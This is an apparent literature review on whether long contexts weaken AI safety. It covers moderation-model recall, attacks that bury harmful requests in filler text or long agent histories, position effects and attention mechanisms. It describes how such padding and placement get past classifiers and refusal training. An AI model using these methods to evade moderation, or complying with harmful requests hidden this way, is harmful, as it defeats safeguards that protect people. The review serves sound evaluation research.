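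In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran six of the models on 320 many-shot jailbreaking inputs, which contain harmful material almost throughout without repeating one passage. Average unsafe recall fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at the longest setting, about 64,000. YuFeng-XGuard-8B accounts for part of the fall, since 88.1% of its outputs were invalid, apparently because the example dialogues drew it away from its own output format. But Qwen3Guard-Gen caught all 320 inputs and PolyGuard missed only one, so the three remaining models, all built on Llama 3.1, must have missed most of the longest inputs to bring the average so low. Because these inputs contain little harmless filler, dilution can't be the cause, and length or the effect of the examples themselves can evidently make some moderation models fail.

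One possible reason is that an input can exceed a model's context window, the longest input it was designed to read. An English text of 32,768 words is about 43,000 tokens. ShieldGemma's base model, Gemma 2, has a window of 8,192 tokens, so its failures at 16,384 words and above may have nothing to do with attention. Qwen3Guard-Gen is built on Qwen3-8B, which handles 32,768 tokens without special extension. Its recall nearly halved between 16,384 and 32,768 words, the range in which inputs pass that limit.

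The context window can't explain the earlier losses. Average recall had already fallen by 29 points at 4,096 words, when inputs still fit within every base model's window. The four moderation models built on Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, never came near that limit with Wikipedia filler, yet their recall still fell by between 39 and 61 points.

A model can also struggle with inputs that fit its window if it learned to classify mostly short texts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) demonstrates this for kNNGuard, a moderation method that needs no training of its own. The main component of kNNGuard runs a prompt through an ordinary language model and compares the activations at the last token with those of 50 safe and 50 unsafe reference prompts. If most of the nearest references are unsafe, the prompt gets a high risk score.

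Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). Averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. The long prompts were natural ones from a safety dataset, with signs of harm throughout. A separate text-comparison method could tell safe from unsafe prompts about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens.

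The cause was largely a mismatch in length. All the reference prompts were short, and activations at the last token shift as inputs grow, whether or not the content is harmful. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with longer references, AUROC rose to 0.722, close to its value on short prompts. When Ronchetti also scored the prompt at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, AUROC rose to 0.828. This suggests that representing a long text by its final token alone probably loses information too.

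Fine-tuned moderation models don't use reference prompts, but developers train them almost entirely on short text, so the boundary they learn between safe and unsafe may also fit long inputs poorly. That would help explain why recall drops even when copies of the harmful passage fill the input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues report that longer inputs also reduce the performance of general language models, even when the models find all the relevant information.

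The repeated-passage control makes it unlikely that length alone causes the failures with Wikipedia filler. A cleaner test would fill the text with many different harmful passages, or hold the length fixed and vary only how many of the words are harmful.

### Conversation, code and Chinese text

Recall also falls when the filler isn't English Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues put 800 of their passages into real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and tested six of the models. The first row below gives the average for the same six models in the main test.

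| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | 49.8 points |
| Conversation | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

Each figure for the three new fillers is based on only 50 harmful passages per length, so gaps of a few points mean little. But models' recall was 15 points higher with code filler than with conversation at 256 words, and 22 points higher at 32,768 words.

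This fits how attention is calculated, since filler interferes more when it more closely resembles what an attention head responds to. Other people's requests to a chatbot look more like a harmful request than program code does. Real conversations may also contain some harmful material, but that would have made the inputs easier to label unsafe, so it can't explain the lower recall. The attention explanation remains a guess without measurements of attention for each filler.

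Chen and colleagues also tested the six models on 960 inputs from a published attack that surrounds a harmful request with harmless text written by a language model. The inputs averaged about 4,600 words, and the models caught 65% of them on average, ranging from 35% for NemotronGuardV2 to 92.5% for Qwen3Guard-Gen. The result matters because an attacker could send such inputs, whereas few people would surround a request with random encyclopedia articles.

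### Does one harmful passage make a document unsafe?

The benchmark treats any input with a harmful passage as unsafe, but a moderation policy might not. A history book that quotes one propaganda slogan is a safe document under most policies. A model that labels the slogan unsafe and the book safe may still recognize the harm and be applying a reasonable rule about whole documents. Qwen3Guard-Gen's drift towards "controversial" also fits this reading, since that label seems apt for a mostly harmless text that contains a harmful passage.

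The argument is weaker for replies. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, thousands of words of encyclopedia text around them don't make the reply safe. Yet in the comparison by share of the text, recall fell at least as far for replies as for prompts. Differences in policy might excuse some of the misses, but probably not most.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs*, avoid the problem by asking for a verdict on each sentence. They gave chat models a numbered list of harmful and harmless sentences, a definition of the harm and a short example, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three datasets covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The models were medium-sized, general-purpose open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, and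 were older than most of the models in *LongGuard*.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

For comparison, Ghorbanpour and Fraser first showed the models one sentence at a time. Recall was mostly high, but lower for implicit harm, such as a slur by insinuation, than for explicit harm:

| Model | Hate speech: explicit / implicit | Offensive language: explicit / implicit | Toxic comments: explicit / implicit |
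|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 95.9% / 87.7% | 94.0% / 80.6% | 99.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 88.5% / 68.6% | 86.6% / 59.1% | 98.2% / 87.9% |
| Mistral | 97.7% / 88.6% | 90.5% / 72.4% | 98.8% / 95.1% |

Some of this recall comes from over-flagging. Half of the sentences in the hate-speech test were harmful, but Llama 3 labelled 76% of all the sentences hate speech, which means it flagged about 60% of the harmless ones.

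In lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, the models found a smaller fraction of the harmful sentences than when they judged each sentence separately. They also over-flagged less, and the number of sentences they flagged was close to the number that were harmful. Part of the drop in recall is therefore a trade-off for fewer false alarms.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser then varied the fraction of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision (the fraction of flagged sentences that are harmful) both rose as harmful sentences became more common. The models' overall score peaked when about 25% of the sentences were harmful. At 50%, it levelled off or fell because the models flagged more harmless sentences, even though they were still getting better at finding harmful ones.

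Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested dilution most directly by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed, at between 10 and 100, and adding harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. They conclude that the models become less sensitive to harmful sentences as harmless ones surround them.

A simpler explanation involves no loss of sensitivity. Suppose a model scores each sentence independently of the rest of the list, then flags the highest-scoring ones until it has flagged as many as are really harmful. If the scores follow bell curves and harmful sentences score two standard deviations higher on average, the model finds 84% of the harmful sentences when they make up half of the list. It finds only 52% when they make up 5%, because there are then many more harmless sentences that might score high by chance. The real models did flag roughly the right number,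 so some of their drop in recall could arise this way. The drop in precision is even less informative, because precision falls as harmful sentences become rarer unless the model flags more selectively.

The effect of length is harder to explain that way. With the proportion of harmful sentences held fixed, recall fell as lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and it kept falling up to 30,000 tokens in Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer inputs. Each sentence is still a smaller part of a longer list, so it may receive a smaller share of attention. But a longer list also requires a longer answer and more careful tracking of sentence numbers. Asking the same models to list, say, every sentence about sport would show how much of the decline is specific to harm.

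In lists, the models still missed more implicit harm than explicit harm. If implicit sentences attract less attention, dilution should also make recall fall sooner for them as text is added. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared the two types at only one length, 1,500 tokens, and the models already missed more implicit harm in single sentences, so their results don't test that prediction.

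## Do chat models refuse less often when the context is long and harmless?

Some do, but the effect varies too much between models to depend on length alone. In tests from 2024 and 2025, filler more than doubled the share of harmful requests that one small open model fulfilled, barely affected a second model, and made a third refuse more often. These tests also require more of a model than the moderation tests do, because a chat model has to find and understand a harmful request in the text to fulfil it, while a moderation model only has to notice a harmful passage.

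### Eighty requests in harmless text

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested four chat models from 2024 and early 2025 on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The models received each request first alone and then with growing amounts of harmless text on the same topic. A classifier judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The figures below are for requests placed before the text, where they succeeded most often.

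| Model | Attack success rate, request alone | Attack success rate, with long harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% |

Llama's increase amounts to 28 more requests out of 80. Gemini's amounts to about five, which is weak evidence of any effect.

Shah and colleagues also measured the non-refusal rate, the share of replies that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. It was consistently higher than the attack success rate, so some replies weren't refusals but weren't much use to an attacker either. In those replies, the model may have discussed the filler, for example, or given an answer too vague to count as a successful attack.

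As the text grew, Mistral refused less often, but its success at the tasks fell slightly. Shah and colleagues think the long text made it worse at completing them. Measuring only refusals would have made Mistral look increasingly dangerous. Its refusals also had less room to fall than the other models' did, because it fulfilled most of the requests even without filler.

The result for Llama is more informative about dilution. Llama carried out far more of the requests with filler, so the filler can't simply have hidden them from the model. If dilution is responsible, it must have weakened the signal that triggers refusal more than it weakened the information needed for the task. This is possible because attention heads differ in how much filler it takes to draw their attention away from a passage. Safety heads might be among the more sensitive ones, but Shah and colleagues didn't measure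 attention in any head.

They conclude that context length itself, even when the text is harmless, is a primary driver of the loss of safety. But in one of their tests, random HTML (the code behind web pages) had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than related text did, so the content of the filler must matter as well as the amount. The prompts with filler also presented the request as a task about a document, which the bare requests didn't, and this difference might account for some of the loss of safety.

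### Harmful requests about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests based on a long document, which are more common than requests surrounded by harmless text. Few people add such text unless they want to get past a model's refusal training. The benchmark has 1,543 test cases, with an average of 5,424 words of context. Crowd workers found web documents on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias, then wrote instructions likely to produce an unsafe reply. The tasks are answering questions, writing something new, brainstorming, summarizing, rewriting and role-playing.

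Lu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 with and without the documents. Their automatic judge, which combines three roles played by GPT-4o mini, matched their hand labels on 92% of 500 replies.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 12.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 25.3 |
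| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.6% | 19.1% | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2% | 13.4% | 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 27.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 69.6% | 35.2% | 34.4 |

The scoring exaggerates the drop. Lu and colleagues ran each case that had a document twice, once with the instruction before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. A model that replied safely 70% of the time in each run would score only 49% if the two runs were independent. The scoring rule could therefore account for up to 20 points of the average drop, but it can't account for most of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which would still have scored about 55%.

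Another problem is that some instructions make little sense without a document. A model asked to summarize the methods of fraud in a text it never received may well reply safely because it has nothing to summarize. However, safety rates fell markedly on all six kinds of task. With documents, the average was 46.3% for question answering and below 30% for writing, brainstorming, summarizing and rewriting.

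These documents also discuss the subject of the harmful request and may supply material for the answer. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters by pairing 400 instructions with three kinds of text of equal length: random words, documents about other harmful subjects, and the instructions' own documents. The GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the instructions' own documents. But the Llama models' safety rates differed only slightly among the three kinds of text, so random words seem to have caused most of the drop in safety that a relevant document did. This is some of the better evidence that added text can weaken refusal by itself, because random words contain neither useful information nor examples of compliance.

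They also varied document length, using 200 cases with more than 8,000 words each. They split each document into 100-word paragraphs and kept only the most relevant ones, up to a given length. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

Dilution fits Llama's results better than GPT-4o's. The instruction's share of the text keeps shrinking long after 500 words, so a model that depended on that share should keep getting worse. GPT-4o had room to get worse, since it still replied safely in 40% of the full-length cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that relevance matters more than length for the GPT-4o models, because the first 500 words were the most relevant part of each document. Even Llama's steady decline could have another cause, because each extra paragraph added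 some material about the harmful subject.

### Does related filler help or hurt?

Shah and colleagues found that related text weakens refusal more than unrelated text does, but Chen and colleagues found that moderation models detect more harmful text when the text around it is related. Half of the inputs in their main benchmark use Wikipedia passages chosen for their similarity to the harmful or harmless text inserted into them. The other half use random passages, with the same insertion, position and total length. Average unsafe recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related passages at all eight lengths. The gain was two to three times as large for replies as for prompts, and it appeared in 14 of the 15 sets of results. The exception was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B.

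Hadeliya and colleagues also compared several kinds of filler, in their tests of tool-using agents. The four comparisons differ in most respects:

| Test | Systems | Related filler | Unrelated filler | Effect of related filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Model-written prose on the request's topic | Random HTML | More harmful requests fulfilled |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models | Web documents on the request's subject | Random words, or documents on other harmful subjects | Fewer safe replies, but only slightly fewer in Llama |
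| Chen and colleagues | 13 moderation models | Similar Wikipedia passages | Random Wikipedia passages | Slightly more harmful passages caught |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano as an agent | Wikipedia articles on the type of harm | Fiction, or random tokens | Harmful tasks completed less fully than with fiction, but more fully than with random tokens |

Shah and colleagues attribute their result to distraction. They suggest that the model mostly disregards unrelated text but attends to related text, which leaves less attention for the harmful request. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text primes the model, keeping its internal representation of risk active until it reads the harmful passage. Both explanations are conjectures, and neither team tested them by comparing attention under related and unrelated filler.

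The conflict more likely comes from the models' different tasks than from differences between the underlying models. LlamaGuard3 and GuardReasoner both started from Llama 3.1 8B, the same base as the chat model in the HTML test, and related filler helped them. A passage about the history of poisons might make a moderation model more likely to flag the text around it, but lead a chat model to treat a question about poisons as schoolwork.

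Moderation models have higher recall when the filler resembles the harmful passage. Distraction alone should lower recall, because similar filler should attract the same attention heads and leave less attention for the passage. But a head that attends to the filler also copies its content forward, and if that content is mildly alarming, it could make up for the lost attention. The higher recall might then reflect a general bias towards answering "unsafe" rather than better detection. This could be tested by checking whether related filler also causes more false alarms on harmless passages.

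One weakness of the HTML test is that it changes the filler's format as well as its topic. Moderation models also coped better with program code than with conversation or ordinary encyclopedia text, so HTML may have less effect as filler because it looks so unlike a request. Chen and colleagues varied only the topic, which makes their comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how chat models behave. The most direct evidence on chat models comes from the test with documents about other harmful subjects, where relevance clearly mattered for GPT-4o but only a little for Llama.

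The agent results don't settle whether models refuse less often when the context is long and harmless. Hadeliya and colleagues measured how fully GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks, and an agent can score low either because it refused or because it got confused.

### Harmful statements that models report as missing

*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models from 2024 with about 1,200 multiple-choice questions across ten tasks, using texts that averaged 41,889 words. Some texts are harmful throughout, such as crime novels, others contain a few harmful statements, and others are harmless but come with a leading question. In most tasks, the answer options describe possible reactions, such as repeating a harmful statement or pointing out what is wrong with it.

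Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the safe response 62% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 55%. The other eight models ranged from 27% to about 50%. Models often chose an option that showed awareness of the harm but wasn't safe, and weak harm recognition can't explain those answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, showed awareness in 74% of its answers but gave a safe response in only 50%.

Huang and colleagues also compared the models' ranks with those on a public safety leaderboard that uses short inputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from first to sixth, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from seventh to third. The leaderboard uses different questions, so the comparison can't show how much safety the models lose when a text gets longer.

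In a task close to the usual needle test, Huang and colleagues inserted a harmful statement into unrelated text, about 26,000 words long on average, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. GPT-4 Turbo showed awareness of the statement in only 33% of cases. To find out why, they dropped the multiple-choice format and inserted either an innocent suggestion for a day out in San Francisco or a criminal one. GPT-4 Turbo found the innocent suggestion but was much more likely to report that the criminal one was missing.

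Dilution by filler can't explain that difference, because only the suggestion changed. Perhaps the model attended less to the criminal wording, or it found the suggestion and avoided repeating it. In the second case, its answer that the statement was missing would be a kind of refusal, although the multiple-choice test would score it as a failure to notice harm. The conclusion that models "tend to ignore" harmful content in long texts is consistent with both explanations.

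Fine-tuning appeared to solve the problem. After Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 11,000 examples from four of the tasks, its rate of safe responses on the inserted-statement task rose from 38% to 98%. On three tasks left out of training, the rate rose by 48 to 81 percentage points. If the model had really learned to find harmful text, this would mean attention doesn't impose a hard limit at these lengths.

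The trained model may not have needed to find the harmful statement to choose the safe answer. It could read up to 32,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues removed the middle of any longer input. A text of 26,000 words is roughly 34,000 tokens, so the cuts probably deleted the harmful statement from some of the longer inputs. The model still chose the safe answer almost every time, so it may have learned to recognize that answer from its wording.

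In the same paper, only a small preliminary experiment varied only length. Huang and colleagues put increasing amounts of irrelevant text before questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and Llama-2-7B-chat's scores fell significantly. But they had extended the model's context window to 16,000 tokens, four times its original size, and didn't check whether the model also got worse at ordinary questions.

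### Agents

An agent's context grows as it works, because every search result and every file it opens stays in the input. Hadeliya and colleagues ran their tests with random tokens as filler on AgentHarm, a set of tasks with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task so that all four of their 2025 models could complete it without the filler.

The refusal rates show no common trend. GPT-4.1-nano's rose as the context grew to 200,000 tokens but was lower at 800,000. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though it isn't clear how far. The paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes a fall by half, which would leave about 40%. GPT-5 refused very often at every length up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate dipped slightly at moderate lengths and jumped as the input approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

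Dilution predicts fewer refusals, so it can't explain the increase in GPT-4.1-nano. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of these refusals. A model might decline a task followed by 200,000 tokens of gibberish because the input looks broken. Refusals fell in Grok 4 Fast, as dilution predicts, but the model also lost all ability to complete harmless tasks.

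In longer contexts, a larger proportion of refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool, especially in Grok 4 Fast. This suggests slower recognition of harm, since the model may have recognized it only when it came to act, not when it first read the task. However, these delayed refusals were a small minority, and some may have occurred because the task began with a search that looked innocent.

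Real agents fill their contexts with their own work, not random tokens. Shah and colleagues describe initial experiments in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came inside a long record of earlier steps. Such a record also gives the model a role and a job to finish, so the two conditions differ in more than length.

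*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including much newer ones, in interactions averaging 14.7 turns, in which a simulated user often tries to get the agent to break a policy. The rate of unsafe completions was 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% for Mistral Large 3. Some agents failed only after several safe steps. But the effect of length is again hard to isolate, because the simulated user adapts to each refusal and permissions can expire partway through a task, which often makes later turns harder.

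The test by Fu and colleagues isolates the effect of length better than other tests of recent models, because it varied only the amount of book text around the requests. The effect again varied by model, from large in Gemini 3 Flash to none in GPT-5.2.

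## Does the position of the harmful passage matter?

Position matters a lot in some models, but it affects detection and refusal differently. Moderation models miss harmful prompts most often when the harmful passage is in the middle of a long input, and catch more when it is at either end. Two chat models complied most often when the harmful request came at the start. Moving a passage doesn't change its share of the text, so dilution in its simplest form can't explain these differences.

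### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect comes from ordinary question answering. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages that a search system could find without the answer. The team moved the answer passage through the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the results were:

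| Passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

Accuracy tends to form a U when plotted against the answer's position, with an advantage at the start (primacy) and at the end (recency). GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in the middle of the list than with no passages; its score without passages was 56.1%. The effect of position was much weaker in Claude-1.3, and LongChat showed mostly primacy.

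All the models scored higher when the other passages were random, but they still did worse at some positions than at others, so strong distractors can't be the only cause of the position effect.

Position affects newer models much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 passages and 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models still did best when the answer was near either end. But in English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was only 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. A gap of 2.1 points is about 10 questions out of 500 and may be due to chance. Accuracy varied even less with position when DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 reasoned before answering.

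These results don't show that the problem has gone away in long inputs. Li and colleagues filled their lists with random passages, which made the task easier than the original, and 20 passages is a short input for a current model. In tests of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally favoured text near the end of the input, and that on long inputs they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites 2025 work in which position bias changed with context length and was marginal in practical retrieval, where misleading passages can also occupy the favoured positions.

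### Why the ends might have an advantage

One proposed cause is causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It gives early tokens more routes to the decision token. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the effect for an untrained model, in which each head spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens it can read. With one layer of attention, every token has the same influence on the last one. With two, the last token reads tokens that have each already averaged everything before them, so the earliest tokens count many times over. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the input's length, its influence after H layers of attention is

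ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where the average influence is 1. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through has an influence of 4.6, one halfway through has 0.69, and one 99% of the way through has 0.01.

This formula produces only a primacy effect. A recency effect appears when the calculation also includes the residual stream, which carries the last token's own content directly to the output.

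Chowdhury then measured the influence of each position in an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, over 2,048 tokens. The ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. The trained version kept the broad U shape but added sharp peaks, which lined up with the boundaries between documents when the input was made of joined excerpts.

Chowdhury acknowledges that influence in this sense isn't the same as accuracy. The predicted recency advantage also applies only to the last token, which in a chat model is a template marker. A harmful passage just before that marker would share this advantage only if training spread it to earlier tokens, which Chowdhury argues it does.

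Position encodings are another proposed cause. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The match score then depends partly on the distance between two tokens, and tends to be higher for nearby ones. Removing the encoding from the untrained Qwen2 made almost no difference to the U shape. That doesn't rule out an effect in trained models, since training could make heads more sensitive to distance.

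*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites earlier findings that tokens at both ends of the context attract attention regardless of their meaning. Attention sinks contribute to this at the start, although attention to the first token isn't necessarily attention to the first passage. In a 2024 experiment that Chowdhury reviews, correcting attention for position improved models' use of information in the middle of the context. This is better evidence than the U shape alone that attention contributes to the problem.

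Training data may matter too. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models rarely learn during training that any part of a long text can be important. Its remedy was to train Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments, of about 128 tokens, within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle. This suggests that the architecture makes the middle harder, but not impossible, to use.

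Fine-tuning models to follow instructions doesn't seem to create the position bias. Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in MPT-30B both before and after fine-tuning, although the gap between the best and worst positions narrowed from nearly 10 points to about 4. A moderation model could therefore inherit the bias from the model it is built on.

### Position and harm detection

Chen and colleagues inserted harmful passages at the start of the input, at the end, and 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. They subtracted average unsafe recall at the three middle positions from average recall at the two ends:

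| Harmful passage | Advantage of the ends at 256 words | Advantage of the ends at 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| In a prompt | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| In a reply | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

So filler lowers recall much more when the harmful passage is in the middle than when it is at either end. Because three of the benchmark's five positions are in the middle, its average recall on long inputs would be higher if harmful passages usually came first or last.

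The effect of position varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the advantage of having the harmful passage at the ends was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B and 38 for both GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. Position made little difference for WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B, which missed nearly every harmful passage at these lengths.

Moderation models detected harmful passages in prompts well at both the start and the end, up to 16,384 words. In replies, they detected them best at the start at every length, and moderately well at best at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the models attend to instructions at both ends of a user's message but to signs of harm mainly at the beginning of a reply.

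Dilution could partly explain why models recognize a harmful passage better at the start of the input. If the passage comes first, a token just after it that relays its content to later tokens has almost no filler to attend to. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage with a lead of 5, in an input of 16,384 words (about 21,500 tokens), the token just after the passage gives it nearly all of its attention when the passage is at the start, 41% when it is in the middle and 26% when it is at the end. Dilution alone would make the end the worst position, but for prompts it wasn't, probably because being close to the decision token makes up for the loss.

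Passages at the end of prompts largely lost their advantage at 32,768 words, where recall for them fell from 55.5% to 31.3%. Some models also produced many invalid outputs at this length, so Chen and colleagues left it out of their comparison of individual models. Another possible cause is software that cuts off inputs longer than a model's context window. A cut at the end would remove these passages first.

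In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, another version of their paper on numbered lists of sentences, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) also found that models generally detected harmful sentences best at the start. They used lists of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the text was harmful, and put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 detected the largest number of harmful sentences when these were in the first third and the smallest number when they were in the last.

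Mistral did slightly better on offensive and toxic sentences in the middle of the list than on those at the start. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that this is because Mistral uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. That is unlikely, because the version they tested, 0.3, doesn't use it. The original Mistral 7B did, but its window of 4,096 tokens would have covered the whole list.

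The poor result for the last third conflicts with the results for moderation models, which did well with harmful prompts at the end. The answer format might explain this, because the models had to list the numbers of the harmful sentences in ascending order, and a model that stopped too soon would miss mostly late ones. The inputs were also much shorter than those in which moderation models showed their largest position effects.

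### Position and refusal

Shah and colleagues placed harmful requests at different positions in 20,000 tokens of related, harmless text and tested how chat models responded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled the most requests when they came at the start, and its attack success rate fell steadily as they moved towards the end. Its non-refusal rate also fell, so the model was refusing more of the later requests, not just failing to carry them out.

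Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also fulfilled requests most often when they came at the start of the text. It both refused and fulfilled requests least often when they came between a quarter and halfway through. Shah and colleagues think it often overlooked requests there, so it neither refused nor produced anything harmful. This looks like the ordinary lost-in-the-middle effect, and it seems hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that position doesn't affect what a model can do.

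The wording that introduced the request changed slightly with its position, which could account for some of the difference. A test of a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The agent's prompt contained a description of the web page, the available actions and a record of earlier steps. Attacks consistently succeeded more often when the harmful task came before this material than when it came after, both for plain requests and for several kinds of published jailbreak.

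Shah and colleagues recommend that software for long documents put the user's request at the end. That may help against this weakness, but attacks can also work when the harmful request comes at the end. The puzzle attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* puts the request after the harmless material, as does an earlier attack that gives models distracting tasks first.

### Why the start helps detection but not refusal

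The two sets of results conflict mainly at the start of the input, where moderation models catch many harmful passages but both chat models complied most.

Part of the answer is that the tasks differ. A moderation model only has to flag a harmful request, but a chat model can also carry it out, so reading the request clearly can lead to either a refusal or a successful attack. Shah and colleagues provide some direct evidence because they measured these two outcomes separately. When the request was in the middle, Qwen rarely refused and attacks rarely succeeded, which fits a reduced ability to find and carry out the request. This doesn't explain Llama's results. Llama refused less often when the request was at the start, but its refusal rate should have stayed the same if position affected only its ability to carry out requests.

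Causal masking and position encodings are unlikely to explain why Llama refused less when the request came at the start, unless fine-tuning or the task also contributed. A request at the start is about 20,000 tokens away from the point where the model chooses the first word of its reply, so the signal to refuse may be weaker by then. But moderation models face similar distances and still do well with passages at the start, including GuardReasoner-8B, which is built on the same base model as the Llama chat model.

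The position test also can't isolate distance, because moving a request towards the end puts more text before it and less text after it. A better test would vary the amount of text before the request and keep the amount after it fixed.

Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training is partly responsible, because its examples usually put a harmful request immediately before the refusal. A chat model might then learn to refuse mainly when the request is close to its reply, whereas a moderation model learns to judge everything in the message. This fits the results for harmful passages at the start of the input better than distance alone, since it explains why two models with the same base could behave differently. It is still a hypothesis, because the team didn't examine or change any model's training data. Researchers could test it by training a chat model to refuse requests at the start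 of long inputs and checking whether the effect of position disappears.

Their comments on attention conflict. They say first that a request at the start probably succeeds because the model pays more attention to it, and elsewhere that models give more weight to nearby tokens. Only the second explanation fits a simple dilution account, in which less attention to the request leads to fewer refusals. If the first is right, Llama complied most when it attended most to the request, so something else must have caused the loss of refusals. Measuring attention to the request at each position, especially in safety heads, would help decide between the two explanations.

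## What happens inside a moderation model as the input grows?

As filler grows around a harmful passage, a moderation model's decision token gives the passage less attention, and its output scores move from "unsafe" towards "safe". Chen and colleagues measured both changes in six models released between 2024 and 2026. But when they directly raised attention to the passage, the models caught only a few more of the harmful passages they had missed.

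The six models are LlamaGuard3-8B, NemotronGuardV2-8B, NemotronGuardV3-8B, PolyGuard-7B, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. All the internal measurements come from unsafe inputs, with prompts and replies pooled.

### Where the attention goes

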